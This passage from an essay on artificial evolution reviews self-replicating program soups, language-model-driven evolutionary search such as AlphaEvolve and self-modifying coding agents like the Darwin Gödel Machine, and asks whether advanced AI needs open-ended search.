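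Part of the same team has since cast doubt on how useful that interaction was. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that identifies a self-copier when it first appears, before it takes over. In the dialect they mainly used, the soup produced its first self-copier after testing about 5 million programs on average. Drawing programs completely at random took 29 million. But only a few byte values are instructions in this language, and when the team drew instructions for half the bytes on average, random sampling took 450,000 programs. When they added one more useful byte value to the instructions, it took 94,000, about a fiftieth of the soup's average.

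The improved sampling relied on people who knew what a self-copier needs. When the team mutated programs at rates like those in the soup, without favouring useful bytes, the search took at least 200 million programs. Interaction was therefore a more efficient way to find a self-copier than uninformed mutation, but less efficient than informed sampling. It was still necessary for a takeover, since a self-copier can't spread if programs never interact.

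### What the soup shows about early hard steps

These experiments show that self-copying can arise without a designer or a fitness score, and in some languages it arises easily. In a version of the language Forth that allows a one-byte self-copier, self-copiers took over nearly every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, the shortest self-copier the researchers could write was 60 bytes, and none appeared in billions of executions. They also designed a SUBLEQ variant that allows a 25-byte self-copier, but none appeared there either. In both SUBLEQ and the variant, self-copiers spread readily once inserted.

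The chance of hitting one particular 25-byte sequence at random is about 1 in 10⁶⁰. Many other sequences might work, but the search would be feasible only if an enormous number did. Self-copying can therefore be almost certain or hopelessly unlikely to arise, depending on the language, and the experiments can't show which language early chemistry resembled. Even within one language, adjusting the byte frequencies changed the wait for self-copying about 300-fold.

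The soup also starts with some of the hardest parts already working. A fixed interpreter runs every program, memory never decays, and programs expend no energy when they run. Prokopenko and colleagues argue that the difficulty lies in getting a code and its interpreter together, but the soup has an interpreter from the start. The origin of self-copying under these conditions is therefore weak evidence about the first cell, and no evidence about complex cells or nervous systems.

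Self-replicators may also fail to last once they exist. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues recount that in Coreworld, an older system, self-replicators of two instructions often took over, but a more complex handwritten one accumulated copying errors and died out.

### Language models that propose the changes

The most useful results of artificial evolution so far come from systems in which a large language model proposes the changes. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keeps a population of computer programs and shows some of the better ones to a language model, which writes modified versions. An automatic test, typically provided by the user, scores the new programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the language model to mutation, and the test to the fitness function.

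Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system matched the best known solution on about 75 percent of more than 50 open mathematical problems and improved on it in 20 percent. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires. A scheduling rule it found recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system helped solve problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and took two days to improve how computers manage short-term storage, work that had previously taken people months. Neither announcement gives the cost of a run.

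In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) evolved coding agents that modify their own code. A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to edit software. The system starts with one simple agent. At each step it picks an agent from an archive, has it rewrite its own code, tests the new agent on programming tasks, and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Better agents are more likely to be picked, but every agent that hasn't reached a perfect score has some chance.

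After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks in a sample of SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20 percent. A version without the archive reached 23 percent, a version in which the original agent made all the changes reached 39 percent, and one that always built on the current best agent reached 39.7 percent. The winning agent's line of descent included two drops in score, which fits the idea that weaker agents can lead to better ones. Each run of the full system on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and took about two weeks, while the versions without the archive or without self-modification cost about $10,000 each.

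*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) describes a successor that can also rewrite the procedure it uses to improve itself. The successor's figures are medians of five runs.

| System | Task | Start | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot, programming in several languages | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Hyperagents | Polyglot | 8.4% | 26.7% |
| Hyperagents | Predicting whether a conference accepts a paper | 0% | 71% |
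| Hyperagents | Designing rewards to train a simulated robot | 0.060 | 0.372 |

The zero for paper review is misleading because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format. An existing system designed by people scored 63 percent. Outside programming, the successor did clearly better than the original Darwin Gödel Machine, but not significantly better than a version of the original that people had adapted to each task by hand. Its improvement methods carried over to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The researchers state that they haven't shown unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes another successor, the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by how productive their whole line of descendants is.

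### How much of this is evolution?

A random change to a working program usually breaks it. A language model has learned from a vast amount of human code, so it proposes the kinds of changes a programmer might try. Evolutionary searches that use a language model this way therefore start with much of what a blind search would have to discover, and their success is weak evidence about how hard it is to find intelligence without that knowledge.

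Some experiments remove selection to see how much it contributes. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two simpler methods on nine mathematical problems, giving each method $20 per problem. Asking a language model for many independent programs and keeping the best did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine. Showing the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully did at least as well on six. They could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so the exact counts aren't very reliable.

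How people set up a problem mattered more than which method they used. For one inequality, AlphaEvolve and the other methods had all improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem, every method they tried reached 0.3482, an improvement almost twenty times as large. Google DeepMind says it set up most of its mathematical experiments in hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent months finding the constraints and rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

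Other comparisons are more favorable to evolution. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) objects that the simple methods don't consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve in any domain, and that they did worse in the three domains it examined. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), a study of software for mobile networks, evolution kept improving over 64 proposals, while prompting alone gained little after its first few. On one numerical task in *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* (2026), evolution beat random sampling by a factor of 1.15. But when *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (2026) counted all the text the model processed under each method, starting from the best program so far brought no clear gain. Selection probably helps on some problems, especially when the run is long enough, but the language model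 supplies much of the ability.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) analysed 121 runs of four such agents. The most common change was to adjust a number in an existing program, and about 30 percent of the lines of code that the agents added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. The best program was typically only four to six steps from the starting one, and most of each run went into branches that contributed nothing to it. Natural selection is also wasteful, but its surviving lineages span billions of generations.

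### Compared with evolution's computation

One full run of the soup takes at most about 9 × 10¹² steps (65,536 pairs, 16,000 epochs and 8,192 steps per pair). At Cotra's rate, one nematode's nervous system performs that many operations in about 27 years. The evolution anchor is 10²⁸ times larger than the full run. A soup of programs run at such a small scale is very unlikely to do much more than copy itself.

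The Darwin Gödel Machine uses far more computation. Suppose the $22,000 for a run paid for text processing at $3 per million tokens (word fragments), and each token took 10¹² FLOP. The run would then use about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP. Training GPT-4 took about 3,000 times as much. On these figures, training the language model that supplies the variation takes far more computation than the evolutionary search that uses it, and the two together are still tiny compared with biological evolution's total.

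### Why artificial evolution levels off

Given the gap in computation, some artificial systems could be stalling only because their runs are short. Life went for more than three billion years without neurons, and someone who watched only the first billion might have concluded that evolution had stalled. A system that levels off after a month could likewise be capable of much more. In several cases, though, a specific limit explains the levelling off better than a lack of time does. More running time can't help an Avida program that has already earned every reward, or a POET walker that can cross every possible course.

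Those cases suggest that the artificial worlds offer too few opportunities. Organisms on Earth constantly create opportunities for others, as plants did for the animals that eat them. According to Hughes and colleagues, Lisa Soros and Stanley consider this one of four conditions necessary for open-ended evolution. The others are that organisms must meet a minimum standard before they can reproduce, that they decide for themselves how to interact with the world, and that the way the system represents them doesn't limit how complex they can become. Tierra arguably comes close to meeting all four, since hosts create opportunities for parasites and programs can grow. It still levelled off, so the conditions may be necessary but not sufficient.

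Representation is the clearest limit in some other systems. A program in the soup, for example, can never be longer than 64 bytes. AdA learned to handle a wider range of tasks when its developers enlarged its neural network, and also when they gave it more tasks, so network size and the number of tasks both seem to have limited it. But room to grow isn't enough by itself, since selection made many of Tierra's programs shorter even though they could have grown longer.

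General intelligence takes a lot of resources, and selection favors it only where an organism meets many different problems that simpler habits can't solve. Selection in Tierra favored programs that copied themselves efficiently. POET produced specialists because each walker had to succeed mainly on its own course. AdA trained on a huge variety of tasks and became able to handle new tasks of the same broad kind. Selecting for breadth seems to produce some breadth, at least within the world the designers have built.

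Simple worlds and a lack of reward for generality therefore seem to explain why some systems have visibly levelled off better than short runs do. Computation is still part of the problem, because richer worlds take more computation to simulate. A useful experiment would run one copy of a system in a richer world and another in its original world for a thousand times as long.

### Does advanced AI need open-ended search?

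Hughes and colleagues think open-endedness is necessary for artificial superhuman intelligence, which they describe as able to do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. Such a system would have to keep making discoveries that are new to people and that people can learn from, which amounts to their definition of open-endedness. They doubt that training on a fixed collection of data can produce this ability. Once an observer has learned the patterns in the data, the output of a model that reproduces them is no longer new, and people seldom record the full process by which they reach a discovery. They think the system has to propose ideas, test them and learn from the results, as scientists do.

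They think language models could make this practical. Most novelty is dull, which had been the difficulty, but a model trained on human writing can partly predict what people find interesting. It can propose variations and help choose among them. Arguing from biology, Solé and Seoane make the related suggestion that AI may need evolutionary dynamics to acquire the traits that separate humans from other animals.

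The argument is weakest where it moves from what an advanced system must be able to do to how engineers must build it, because a system could make endless discoveries after ordinary training. Hughes and colleagues concede that a suitable fixed dataset could exist in principle and argue only that nobody could efficiently collect it in advance. They also concede that a model's answers depend on what it has just read, so a model with fixed training might still produce new ideas when given new material. The claim that open-endedness is "essential" then becomes a claim about the most efficient route, which is harder to prove.

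Hughes and colleagues also predicted in 2024 that gains from larger models trained passively on human data would soon level off. Models have improved greatly since then, and some have helped to solve open problems in mathematics. But developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from a score. Hughes and colleagues list this among the routes to open-endedness, so both sides can cite the progress as support.

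The case is even weaker for human-level AI. A system could match people across nearly all domains and then level off, as AdA did in its own small world. Engineers can also set goals and write tests for many of the abilities they want, as AlphaEvolve's users do, rather than wait for an open-ended search to find them. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that directing an open-ended system towards any objective while keeping it open-ended is an unsolved problem.
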